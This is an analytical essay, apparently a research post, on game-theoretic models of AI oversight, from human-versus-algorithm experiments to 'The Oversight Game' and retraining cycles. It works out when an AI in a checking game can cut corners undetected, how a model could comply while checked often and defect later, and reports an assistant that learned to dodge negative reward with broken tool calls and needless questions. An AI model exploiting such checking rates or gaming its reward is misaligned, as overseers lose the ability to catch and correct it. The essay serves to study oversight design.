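People in the Washington experiments slid a cursor towards the lowest point of a cost curve, but an overseer either checks a piece of work or doesn't. Researchers have also had people make such discrete choices, or set prices and quantities, against computer programs. In these experiments, sometimes the person never settles, and sometimes the person and the program settle on an outcome other than the predicted equilibrium. More practice might help a person who hasn't settled, but it would only entrench an outcome the pair has already settled on.

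### Opponents with fixed odds

The simplest program picks its actions with fixed probabilities, much as an AI model does between training updates. Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, had 102 students play 200 rounds against such a program without telling them that their opponent was a program. Each side chose Left or Right. The row player won 1 from the column player if both chose Left, 2 if both chose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two thirds of the time. The program chose Left at one of ten rates between 19% and 91%.

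In the last 100 rounds, about two thirds of the students clearly favoured their best response. They generally earned more than the equilibrium payoff when the program was more than 15 percentage points from its equilibrium rate, but had little to gain when it was closer. Individuals differed widely, and some column players failed to profit even when the program chose Left only about 30% of the time.

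If an overseer needed the same margin, an AI in the checking game could cut corners on 35% of actions instead of 20% before she reliably responded. If she kept checking a quarter of the time, undetected cut corners would make up 26% of all actions. An overseer's margin is probably wider, because the students saw their opponent's move after every round and an overseer does not.

In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play against a program that used its equilibrium mixture. This left people no incentive to play their own equilibrium mixture, and only a minority did. In a zero-sum game, more people's choices fitted an equal split between the two actions than fitted the equilibrium mixture. *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy* (2014), a later analysis of play against an equilibrium program, found that people mixed their actions but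 kept changing their behaviour over time.

### Opponents that learn

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi matched 76 people against two programs that learned as they played, for 100 rounds each. One program used fictitious play. The other, called the influence model, also estimated how its own moves would change what the person did next.

Both players would earn the same in equilibrium, where the favoured player would choose the action with their highest possible payoff two thirds of the time and the tempted player would choose theirs only a third of the time. The high payoff tempts the second player to choose that action more often. One passage in the paper gives the tempted player's equilibrium rate as two thirds, but the paper's own analysis fits one third.

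When 64 other people played this game against each other, the tempted players chose the tempting action 48% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45% in the next 100, and they earned less than their opponents. Against the programs, the tempted players again earned less than the favoured players, and they stayed further from equilibrium, whichever program they faced. The favoured players played closer to equilibrium and earned more against fictitious play than against the more sophisticated influence model.

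In the checking game, the AI is the tempted player. Its highest payoff comes from cutting corners, which it should do a fifth of the time at equilibrium, while the overseer's comes from not checking, which she should do three quarters of the time. This difference doesn't settle who would gain, although it might seem to favour the overseer, because Griessinger and colleagues also cite an earlier inspection game in which the inspected employee had the strategic advantage.

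Adaptive opponents are also harder to learn against. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* reports an experiment in which people faced three kinds of defence. They had the most difficulty learning against an adaptive defence, followed by a randomised equilibrium strategy.

### People who lead their opponent

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) uses a game in which two firms each choose how much to produce. Every unit costs 1 to make and sells for 109 minus the firms' total output. In the Nash equilibrium, both produce 36 and earn 1,296. Firms that follow a simple learning rule, best responding to each other's last output, reach this equilibrium within a finite number of rounds. If one firm can commit to producing 54, the other's best response is 27, and the leader earns 1,458 while the follower earns 729.

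The researchers had 681 people each play 40 rounds against one of five learning programs. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list, and fifty played in a laboratory for money. Participants knew that their opponent was a program but not which rule it followed. The average outputs were as follows, with the person's first.

| Program's rule | Internet | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
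| Best response to the last round | 52, 28 | 49, 29 |
| Fictitious play | 46, 32 | 41, 34 |
| Trial and error | 49, 32 | 38, 35 |
| Reinforcement of profitable outputs | 47, 36 | 43, 38 |
| Imitation of the more profitable firm | 46, 48 | 40, 45 |

Average play against the best-response program came close to the leader's outcome, but only a minority of people led consistently. About 19% of first-time players and 32% of those who played again produced at least 50 in nearly every round. Fictitious play takes longer to lead, because each new move is only one entry in the growing record it responds to, but people pushed that program's output down too. Dürsch and colleagues call this strategic teaching, which means accepting lower profits for a while to change what the opponent does later.

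One participant did better still by repeating the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42. Producing 108 lost money in that round but made the program produce nothing in the next. The participant then made large profits over three rounds while the program's output recovered. This cycle earns an average of 1,520 per round, which is more than steady leadership earns and only 2 less than the best possible four-round cycle.

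People can't lead the imitation program in this way. If the person raises output, both firms' profits fall, but the firm producing more still earns more than its rival, so the program copies the higher output. Total output rose far above the Nash level and profits collapsed. The reinforcement program sometimes got stuck by chance, and the most successful player overall faced one that had settled at outputs of around 10.

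The payoffs were identical in all these pairings, but the outcomes differed depending on the program's learning rule. Money also mattered, since people in the laboratory produced less and stayed closer to the Nash output. An oversight game's payoff table would therefore not be enough to predict how an overseer and a model will play, even in a game as easy to learn as this one.

### Networks trained to steer people

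The participant with the four-step cycle had to find the program's weakness alone. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) automated the search for weaknesses in people. They trained a neural network on recorded play to predict human choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. They tested the adversary on real people without training it further.

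In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might hide a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials, so neither was better overall. It still got people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. It achieved 76% against the simulated person, so most of the effect carried over to real people.

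The adversary had less effect in a task where people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. It rearranged the rare symbols without seeing how each person was doing, and this raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

The last task has an equilibrium that people's choices can be compared with. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing in the last round, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in equilibrium the investor never sends anything. But the human investors sent money, and sent more after a generous repayment. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as trustee repaid generously at first, cut its repayments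 sharply later and returned nothing at the end. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, used the same responsiveness to narrow the gap between the two players' earnings.

An AI trained against a simulated overseer could learn a similar pattern, complying while the overseer checks often and cutting corners once she checks less. Her checking rate might have stopped changing by then. The trust task also shows that the one-shot prediction can leave out a lot when people respond to what happened before.

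### Prices above the one-shot equilibrium

Repetition matters even when both players are fully rational, as long as neither knows which round will be the last. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, uses a simple market that shows why. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. Firms set whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and have no costs. If they set the same price, they share the customers.

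When two firms both charge 4, each earns 120 a round. This is not an equilibrium in a single round, because a firm that charges 3 instead takes the whole market and earns 180. Werner's benchmark for one-shot play is a price of 1, where each firm earns 30. With two firms, a price of 2 is also a one-shot equilibrium, but no higher price is.

Now suppose there is always a 95% chance of another round, which makes 20 rounds on average. Each firm plans to charge 4 until one of them undercuts, and 1 in every round after that. If both keep to the plan, each earns an average of 120 × 20 = 2,400. A firm that undercuts earns 180 once and then 30 in each of the 19 further rounds expected, or 750 in total. The high price is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, and remains one unless the chance of another round falls below 40%. The firms can sustain it without an agreement, as long as they remember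 past prices and would lose more in future profits than they would gain by undercutting.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in simulations that Q-learning algorithms consistently learn to price above the competitive level. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it moves its estimate for the price it chose towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best next choice. When the situation includes past prices, a Q-learner can learn to punish a rival's price cut without being programmed to.

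Werner trained such algorithms against each other, then froze them and had people play in the same market. In two-firm markets, a person and an algorithm set prices similar to those of two people, while two algorithms set higher prices than either of these pairs. In three-firm markets, one algorithm made prices more competitive than in all-human markets, but prices could rise again as more firms used algorithms. The most successful algorithms had learned to keep a price that worked and change one that didn't. Outcomes in mixed markets varied greatly because people used very different strategies against the algorithms.

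*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) found the opposite effect when one of three firms used an algorithm. Each firm chose a high or a low price. A low price always earned a firm more in a single round, but each firm earned 800 if all three chose high and only 480 if all three chose low. The algorithm started high, then chose high with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with three people, though the firm using the algorithm earned less than its rivals. *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of the study, found no significant difference in four-firm markets.

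The contrast suggests that the effect depends on the algorithm's rule rather than on whether an algorithm is present. In Normann and Sternberg's experiment, telling participants whether they faced an algorithm made no significant difference. However, *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) found smaller price bubbles in an asset market when people expected algorithmic traders.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, especially when cooperation was risky. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) argues that studies may overestimate the risk of algorithmic collusion if they ignore whether people choose to use the algorithms.

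### Repeating the checking game

Overseers and AI systems usually interact repeatedly, and repetition changes the checking game in the same way it changes the market. Suppose each action has a 95% chance of being followed by another, and the overseer always finds out afterwards what the AI did. Under one possible arrangement, she never checks and the AI cuts a corner on every tenth action. If either departs from this, both return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium.

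An extra shortcut would gain the AI 2 immediately, but it would lose future shortcuts worth about 3.1, even if it had just used its allowance. If the overseer checked on the tenth action, she would lose 1 instead of 5, but she would then lose an average of 1 on every later action instead of 0.5. So neither gains by deviating. The overseer never checks, yet undetected corner-cutting is 10% instead of the 15% in the one-shot equilibrium, and both sides do better.

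If the game is repeated and both sides care enough about the future, other equilibria are possible, with undetected corner-cutting anywhere from zero to almost 20%. It can't be higher, because the overseer can limit her loss to 1 per action by always checking. Full compliance without any checks is impossible, because the AI has nothing to lose by taking a shortcut. It earns 0 by complying and would also average 0 after a return to the one-shot equilibrium. Repetition can support the commitment to check just over a quarter of the time, provided the AI can observe the overseer's checking rate and would stop complying if it fell.

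The 15% figure remains one of the repeated game's equilibria, but a safety case that relies on it must give a reason to exclude the others. Limited memory may be one. Werner notes that punishment strategies can't arise in algorithms that don't remember past rounds. An AI model that starts every session afresh, and whose training never spans more than one action, can't take part in an equilibrium that depends on such strategies. Long sessions, stored notes or training on extended tasks would remove that barrier. These equilibria also require the overseer to learn about shortcuts she didn't check for. If the damage surfaces months later or never, her threat to resume checking does little to deter them.

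## Two language models trained as agent and overseer

*The Oversight Game*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, uses language models as both the AI and the overseer, whereas the pricing and matrix games had algorithms play against people. The AI and the overseer also share one reward, which makes it possible to prove that their learning can converge.

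The AI in this game is a finished system with frozen weights. At each step it proposes an action, and a separate policy chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask. At the same time, the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the policy asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

This gives the overseer less power than in the checking game, where a check works whether or not the AI cooperates. If the AI gained 2 from every shortcut that went through, as it does in that game, asking could only put that gain at risk. It would never ask, and every shortcut would go through however often she oversaw. Overman and Bayati leave out forced overrides because they want to know what leads an AI to defer voluntarily. They are concerned with people who trust a system too much or can't keep up with it, not with a system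 that works against them.

The main design trains both players on the same reward, which includes separate penalties for each unsafe action, each time the agent asks and each time the overseer oversees. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe but doesn't need to know what reward the original system learned from.

### Why a shared reward lets learning settle

A game with a shared reward is the simplest kind of Markov potential game. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines this class for players who move together through a series of states and add up their rewards, with later rewards counting for less. As in any potential game, there must be a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected total reward whenever that player alone changes policy, for every player and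 every starting state. When the reward is shared, the expected shared total serves as Φ.

In independent policy gradient, each player follows the gradient of her own expected total. A change in her policy changes her total and Φ by the same amount, so the players' separate updates together make one gradient step that increases Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ never falls, and play can't circle as it does in the checking game. Φ stops rising only where no player can improve her total by a small change to her policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that such a point is a Nash equilibrium, because with the others' policies fixed, each player faces a single-player problem in which a policy that no small change improves is optimal.

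The guarantee is much weaker on speed. The number of steps needed to bring each player's possible gain below ε grows as 1/ε² if the players know their exact gradients, and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from sampled play. The bound for exact gradients also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10 billion, so the bound is too large to explain why a real run settles in a few thousand steps.

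A game can lack a potential even if the players have no conflict over any single step. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, player A gets 2 per step in one state and player B gets 2 per step in another, whatever they do there. The state stays the same if their actions match and changes if they differ. In A's state, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in fixed actions, so this game isn't one. An overseer and an AI could have the same problem if the AI did better in states that gave it more freedom and the overseer did better in others.

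### The local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati compare two policies for the AI that differ in only one state, where one asks and the other plays, while the overseer's policy stays fixed. They prove that if playing in that state is at least as good for the AI as asking, it is also at least as good for the human.

The proof splits each player's total into Φ and a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. When the AI switches from asking to playing, its remainder doesn't change, so Φ changes by exactly the AI's gain. The human's total changes by the same amount plus any change in her remainder. The ask-burden assumption is that her remainder doesn't fall when the AI asks less, so she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

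With a shared reward, the theorem adds nothing, because the two totals are identical. It is more informative when the rewards differ. In one such version, the human can correct the AI only by shutting it down, and an ask lowers only her reward. The ask-burden assumption then holds if letting the AI act is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. But this condition excludes the most worrying case, in which the AI gains more from staying on than the human does.

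An approximate version of the guarantee allows each player a private reward of up to κ per step. The human may then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI switches to playing. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 200. The penalty for an unsafe action in the first experiment below is 50, so the guarantee would allow a loss there as large as the penalty for four unsafe actions.

### The training runs

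The first experiment uses a 10-by-12 grid. Overman and Bayati trained a system to walk along dirt corridors to a goal, froze it, and then put lava at three places on the corridors. Left alone, the system walks through all three. The overseer can recognise danger but doesn't know the way, so she corrects the system with a random move that avoids the lava. An unsafe move lowers both players' payoffs by 50, while each ask and each act of overseeing lowers them by 0.1.

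At first, both players intervened at about half of all steps. Within 2,500 training iterations, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. By the end, the intervention rate had fallen to 28.2%, and the system still reached its goal. The players had learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and they mostly left the system alone elsewhere.

The researchers also tried unequal costs, 0.05 for the AI to ask and 0.5 for the overseer to oversee. Violations again fell to zero, but the AI asked at about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw at about 32%. So at no fewer than about 8% of steps, the AI asked and the overseer trusted it, which means the AI incurred the cost of asking without changing the outcome. This suggests that play had settled near an equilibrium but not exactly at one.

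The second experiment uses ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants carry out vague instructions with tools such as email and payment services. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 converted the benchmark's 144 scenarios into sequences of about ten states each, around two of them risky, and judged how likely and how severe the harm would be. In one scenario, a user wants party guests to have access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but gives no end time. If the assistant sets the duration and the overseer doesn't correct it, there is a 75% chance of a violation, with a penalty of 40. If the assistant asks and the overseer oversees, there is no violation. Each ask and each act of overseeing carries a penalty of 3.

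Both players used the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B. Each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training changes while the rest of the model stays fixed. Across ten runs, the average reward on 30 scenarios held back from training rose from about −20 to +8.4. The table gives the average rates at the end of training.

| | AI asks | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
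| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Overman and Bayati report rewards and action rates for these runs but not violations, which can be estimated from the action rates. At first, each player intervened at about 85% of risky states. If their lapses were independent, the share of risky states without correction fell from about 28% to under 1%. With a 70–95% chance of harm at each uncorrected state, violations would have fallen from around a fifth or a quarter of risky states to under 1%.

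The comparisons with other strategies are more limited. For the smart-lock scenario, the researchers calculate an expected reward of about +21 for asking and overseeing only at the risky states, −32 for never doing either and −18 for always doing both. They didn't train a single model to decide alone when to stop, which would be the natural alternative when both players have the same reward. They trained two partly because penalties may differ between the players, but the players shared a reward in the tool-use runs.

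### A language model in the overseer's place

No person took part in either experiment. The overseer in the tool-use runs was the same language model as the AI, with a different adapter, and it read the same description of each state. Two players that share a model are likely to agree on what looks risky. A person may disagree with the AI about the risk, and would then oversee at steps where the AI doesn't ask and trust at steps where it does.

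The prompts also told the AI to ask, and the overseer to oversee, when an action was risky or the task was unclear. Training therefore sharpened a division of labour already described in the instructions. The instructions probably also help explain why both players intervened in most risky states from the start.

The amount of practice would be unrealistic for a person. Each tool-use run had up to 3,200 tasks (200 iterations of 16), and the gridworld had 80,000 walks (2,500 iterations of 32). Feedback was also unusually fast. In the tool-use runs, any penalty arrived in the same step as the decision that caused it, so training worked even though it credited each decision with only that step's reward.

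A designer can choose the AI's training reward but not a person's costs and aims. Overman and Bayati present the conditions of their theorems as specifications for the designer to meet, and they leave tests with human overseers to future work. According to the lay summary of *The Oversight Game* on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, people who are asked too often stop giving useful responses. In both experiments, however, the cost and effectiveness of overseeing did not depend on how often the AI asked.

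### A second equilibrium without oversight

Even when learning is certain to reach an equilibrium, it may reach the wrong one. Leonardos and colleagues note that policy gradient leads to a point where the potential function Φ levels off, which may not be its highest point.

A single step of the Oversight Game shows this. Suppose the proposed action would cause an expected harm of D, a correction would prevent it, and asking and overseeing each reduce the payoff by 0.1. Each cell gives the payoff that both players receive.

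| | Overseer oversees | Overseer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | −0.2 | −D − 0.1 |
| AI plays | −D − 0.1 | −D |

If D is above 0.1, always asking and always overseeing is a strict equilibrium, meaning that either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. Never asking and never overseeing is also a strict equilibrium, however large D is, because an AI loses 0.1 and gains nothing by asking an overseer who always trusts, as does an overseer by overseeing an AI that never asks.

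Let *a* be the rate at which the AI asks and *h* the rate at which the overseer oversees. The AI gains *h*D − 0.1 by asking rather than playing, and the overseer gains *a*D − 0.1 by overseeing rather than trusting. Both rates rise when both are above 0.1/D and fall when both are below it. For two gradient learners with equal learning speeds, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is exactly *a* + *h* = 0.2/D.

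When D = 50, as at the edge of the lava, the tipping point is a rate of 0.2% for each player. Fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of starting rates lead to the unsafe equilibrium, so two players who begin by intervening half the time will not reach it.

When D = 0.3, the tipping point is one third. If both players start at a rate of 0.2, asking and overseeing each have a net gain of 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.04, so both rates fall to zero and the players lose 0.3 per step. If both start at 0.5, the net gain is 0.05, so both rates rise to 1 and the players lose 0.2 per step. About 22% of all pairs of starting rates lead to the unsafe equilibrium.

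If the lava destroyed the system on only 0.6% of crossings, the penalty of 50 would still give an expected harm of D = 0.3. The players would have trouble learning that the lava was dangerous, because about 82% of batches of 32 uncorrected crossings would contain no accident.

The tool-use runs started far from the unsafe equilibrium. At the smart lock's two risky states, the expected harm is about 30 and each intervention carries a penalty of 3, so the tipping point is about 10% if we ignore later effects. Both players began near 85%, so we can't tell from these ten runs what would happen if the overseer began at 5%. The paper's appendix calls them the ten "successful" runs, so there may have been others.

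The local alignment theorem doesn't rule out the unsafe equilibrium. On the earlier path from 0.2 when D = 0.3, both players gain each time the AI asks less, because the overseer ignores most asks anyway, and both gain each time she oversees less. Their shared loss falls from 0.328 to 0.3 per step, and every change along the path is consistent with the theorem. They would lose only 0.2 if both started intervening together, but neither can gain by doing so alone.

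Overman and Bayati also prove that the safe pair of policies with the least oversight is an equilibrium, provided that neither player may switch to an unsafe policy. They show that, under an extra condition, a large enough penalty makes the highest point of Φ safe. Neither result establishes that learning reaches that point from a given start.

An organisation can influence the outcome by fixing how often the overseer oversees while the AI trains. At D = 0.3, overseeing half the time makes asking worthwhile for the AI, even if it has never asked before. Once the AI asks more than a third of the time, overseeing raises the overseer's payoff and she no longer needs the fixed rate. Until then she has to accept a loss, because overseeing an AI that never asks lowers her payoff by an average of 0.05 per step and achieves nothing.

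This only makes sense if her corrections work. If she were so tired of being asked that her corrections prevented only half the harm, full oversight would lower the payoff by 0.2 per step and prevent 0.15 in harm. The equilibrium without oversight would then be the better of the two.

### Hazards the overseer cannot see

Both players in the Oversight Game know how risky each state is, or can learn it. Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps the same choices and shared reward, but the AI knows something about its proposal that the overseer doesn't, and the overseer knows her own preferences, which the AI has to guess. Actions in one round don't change the physical situation in the next, although both players can learn from what happens.

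In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to lift an item off a high shelf at speed. Its sensors can detect a damaged bracket that the operator can't see. The lift is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of damage at 0.30, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the lift go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

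Now suppose the bracket is damaged. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the operator would trust the robot even if it asked, because she doesn't treat asking as evidence of danger. The robot therefore does better by not asking, and the load will probably fall, even though both players want to avoid this and the robot has the information to prevent it.

They could instead agree that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and that the operator stops the lift when it asks. The robot thinks there is a one-half chance that she cares about the hazard. Asking about a damaged bracket is still worthwhile, because that chance is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Before anyone knows the state of the shelf, the average benefit of this arrangement is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round. The operator's estimate of the hazard affects the size of this benefit but not whether asking is worthwhile.

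The one-round game also has an equilibrium in which the agent never asks and the operator ignores asks, so this is another problem of equilibrium selection. The operator never learns what an ask would mean because she never receives one, just as the overseer who never orders a shutdown never learns that the AI would comply.

Tong analyses two possible remedies over repeated rounds. The first is passive learning, in which the robot keeps acting and the operator learns from the results. In the warehouse, a single lift from a damaged shelf is always enough to push her estimate of the chance of damage above her threshold. The lift has a 90% chance of ending in a fallen load or dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf. Even the mildest outcome is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. But the lift causes an average loss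 of 840, so passive learning is no remedy for harm that an organisation can't tolerate even once.

Passive learning takes much longer when the outcomes are less informative. Suppose accidents follow 4% of lifts from damaged shelves and 2% of lifts from sound ones, and the operator's estimate and threshold stay the same. By Tong's formula, the average number of lifts before she starts to intervene is then between 22 and 110.

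The other solution is active signalling, where the robot asks whenever there is a hazard. The operator has already chosen to trust it by the time it first asks, so that lift goes ahead. From the next round on, she treats the hazard as certain and stops the robot. Signalling does better than never asking if the chance that she cares about the hazard is above 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 when γ = 0.9. Tong doesn't compare signalling with passive learning and leaves the best combination of the two as an open problem.

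Active signalling works only if the operator knows that the robot asks if and only if there is a hazard. If she ignored asks because nobody had told her this, more asks alone wouldn't help. Telling her to stop the robot whenever it asks could prevent even the first accident, and would require nothing of her until it asked.

Training can make asks more informative. In the tool-use runs, the untrained AI asked in about 85% of risky states and 40–50% of safe ones. If one state in five is risky, about 32% of its asks would come from risky states, just below the warehouse operator's threshold. After training, about 86% would. But an operator who learned early in training how often an ask meant risk would ignore asks, and the AI might then learn to stop asking before its asks became worth her attention.

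## Models retrained in rounds while overseers adapt slowly

In the tool-use and gridworld runs, both players updated after every batch. Actual overseers and models rarely update at the same pace. Developers may leave a model unchanged for months while the overseer adjusts every week, or update it several times a day while the overseer's habits stay the same. If one party adapts much faster than the other, the analysis is simpler, because one can work out where the fast party settles for each strategy of the slow one and then study the slow one alone.

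### What a difference in speed requires

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two quantities that change together in noisy steps. Both quantities' steps shrink over time, but the slow quantity's steps shrink faster and become negligible relative to the fast quantity's. The fast quantity then stays close to the value it would settle at if the slow one were held fixed, and the slow quantity moves as if the fast one were always at that value.

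The main condition is that, with the slow quantity held fixed at any value, the fast one converges to a single resting point wherever it starts. This resting point must also change continuously with the slow quantity. Both quantities must stay bounded, and the noise must average out.

Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, applied this idea to players who see only their own payoffs and gradually shift towards a noisy best response. If the second of two players is much faster, a single equation describes the first:

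dσ/dt = β₁(β₂(σ)) − σ.

Here σ is the slow player's mixture of actions, β₂(σ) is the fast player's noisy best response to it, and β₁ gives the slow player's noisy best response to β₂(σ). Leslie and Collins proved that play converges in two-player games that are zero-sum or have a shared payoff. Play also converges in Shapley's example, the ring game, where learners with equal speeds can cycle forever.

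Leslie (2025), in *Multiple-timescales learning in games*, says that he has yet to find a two-player game where the equation fails to converge, and that Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result does not apply to it. Neither player knows the other's payoffs, but the slow player's path still depends on the fast player's payoffs, because the fast player has always finished responding by the time the slow player adjusts. The guarantee covers only the long run, and Leslie calls the rate of convergence "the elephant in the two-timescales room".

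### A fast AI in the checking game

If the AI best responds instantly, it cuts every corner when the overseer checks less than 25% of the time and complies when she checks more. Borkar's condition fails at exactly 25%, because any rate of corner-cutting is a best response there and the AI's behaviour jumps as her checking rate passes that point.

A slow, myopic overseer adjusts her checking rate based only on what checking is currently worth. While the AI cuts corners, she raises the rate at a speed of 4 (5*q* − 1 with *q* = 1), and while it complies, she lowers it at a speed of 1. Her rate therefore converges to 25%, whether it starts above or below that level. The AI's behaviour settles only on average, with short bursts of cutting corners that add up to a fifth of the time.

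A fast AI that follows its payoff gradient does not keep the overseer's checking rate steady in the same way. If it learns 100 times as fast as she does, the simple learners' ellipse becomes very flat. Her checking rate stays between 23% and 27%, but corner-cutting still swings between 0 and 40%. An organisation that tracked only its checking rate would wrongly conclude that play had settled.

Some noise in the AI's choices restores Borkar's condition. With a noise level of 0.5, the AI has one resting point for each checking rate, and that point shifts smoothly as the checking rate changes. The slow overseer settles at 34% checking and the AI at 20% corner-cutting, as in the earlier calculation where only the AI had an entropy bonus. For a myopic overseer, then, the difference in speed affects whether play reaches the resting point but not where that point is. Her loss there is 1 per action,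 as in the Nash equilibrium.

The overseer can do better by anticipating the AI's response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study a slow leader who considers both the direct effect of changing her action and its effect through the follower's response. At the point where the overseer would otherwise settle, checking one percentage point more has no direct effect on her loss, but it reduces corner-cutting from 20% to about 18%, which lowers her loss by about 0.08. If she takes this into account, she keeps raising her rate until she checks 49% of actions. The AI then cuts corners on about 2%, and her loss is 0.54. If the AI makes no mistakes, she can stop just above 25%, and her loss is about 0.25.

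This calculation needs the noise because Fiez and colleagues find the slope of the follower's response by dividing by the curvature of its payoff, and without noise the AI's payoff is a straight line with no curvature. The overseer also needs to know the AI's payoffs, or try different rates and wait for the AI to respond. People in the experiment by Isa and colleagues seem to have done something similar when the machine adapted quickly. Even then, Fiez and colleagues caution that outside zero-sum games, a slow leader and a fast follower may cycle or settle at a point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium.

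### Retraining every ten weeks

Ordinary training adds a delay. Suppose developers retrain the model every ten weeks, and each release is a best response to the checking rate on its release date. The overseer starts by checking 20% of actions and changes that rate by 0.01(5*q* − 1) a week, so it rises by 4 percentage points a week if the release always cuts corners and falls by 1 point a week if it always complies.

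| Weeks | Release | Checking rate | Undetected cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Cuts every corner | Rises from 20% to 60% | Fall from 80% to 40% |
| 11–20 | Complies | Falls from 60% to 50% | 0% |
| 21–30 | Complies | Falls from 50% to 40% | 0% |
| 31–40 | Complies | Falls from 40% to 30% | 0% |
| 41–50 | Complies | Falls from 30% to 20% | 0% |

After 50 weeks, she is back to checking 20% of actions and the cycle starts again. Corner-cutting averages 20%, as the equilibrium predicts, but no single release cuts corners at that rate. Checking averages 40% instead of the predicted 25%. Undetected corner-cutting averages about 12%, slightly below the predicted 15%, but all of it comes from one release. In that release's first week, it cuts corners undetected in four out of five actions.

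A release that cut corners on exactly a fifth of actions would leave the overseer's checking rate unchanged. Training doesn't produce such a release, because the best response to any checking rate other than 25% is to cut corners always or never. From the third week, the overseer checks more than 25% of actions, so a release that always cuts corners would do better by complying. Over its ten weeks, it loses an average of more than 1 per action.

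Other starting rates lead to the same pattern of one release that cuts every corner and four that comply. The lowest checking rate in the cycle ranges from about 15% to 25%, and the average from about 35% to 45%, depending on the starting rate.

The overseer couldn't detect the cycle from her average loss. Her loss per action is 1 + (1 − *p*)(5*q* − 1), and her checking rate *p* rises or falls in proportion to 5*q* − 1. Her loss is therefore above 1 while *p* rises and below 1 while it falls. Over a complete cycle these differences cancel, so her average loss is about 1, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

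More frequent retraining makes the swings in checking smaller. With weekly releases, the overseer's checking rate stays between about 24% and 29%, although the AI still cuts every corner for one week in five. If developers retrain the model only every 40 weeks, she reaches the 100% limit halfway through a release that cuts every corner. Two compliant releases then bring her back to 20%, so one release in three cuts every corner. Corner-cutting therefore averages 33%, and even the average no longer matches the prediction.

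Old training data makes the swings larger. If each release in the ten-week example responds to the checking rate ten weeks before its release date, the cycle lasts 100 weeks. Two releases in a row fail to comply, the next eight comply, and checking swings between 10% and 90%.

### Which party is faster?

The two-timescale analysis doesn't apply to either party in the ten-week example, because neither has settled when the other moves. The AI moves fully to its best response, but only once every ten weeks. The overseer adjusts every week, but during the bad release her checking rate reaches only 60%, when her best response would be to check everything.

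When one party adapts faster than the other, the faster party becomes the follower. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies institutions that use a model to make decisions about people, who change their behaviour in response. It shows that an institution can make itself the follower by updating its model faster than people adapt. Sometimes both sides are better off this way than under the standard analysis, which treats the institution as the leader and assumes that people respond instantly.

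In the checking game, each side does better by leading, so each would prefer to adapt more slowly than the other, provided it anticipates the other's response.

Some models are already retrained faster than most people change their habits. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, described a system that trains the assistant on users' reactions and produces a new version every five hours. Cursor says the user "oversees and directs" the assistant's actions. According to a summary by daily.dev, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the assistant also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions.

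An assistant updated every five hours may still move only a small step towards the better action with each version. It is then less like an instant best responder and more like the fast gradient learner, whose corner-cutting keeps rising and falling while the checking rate hardly changes.
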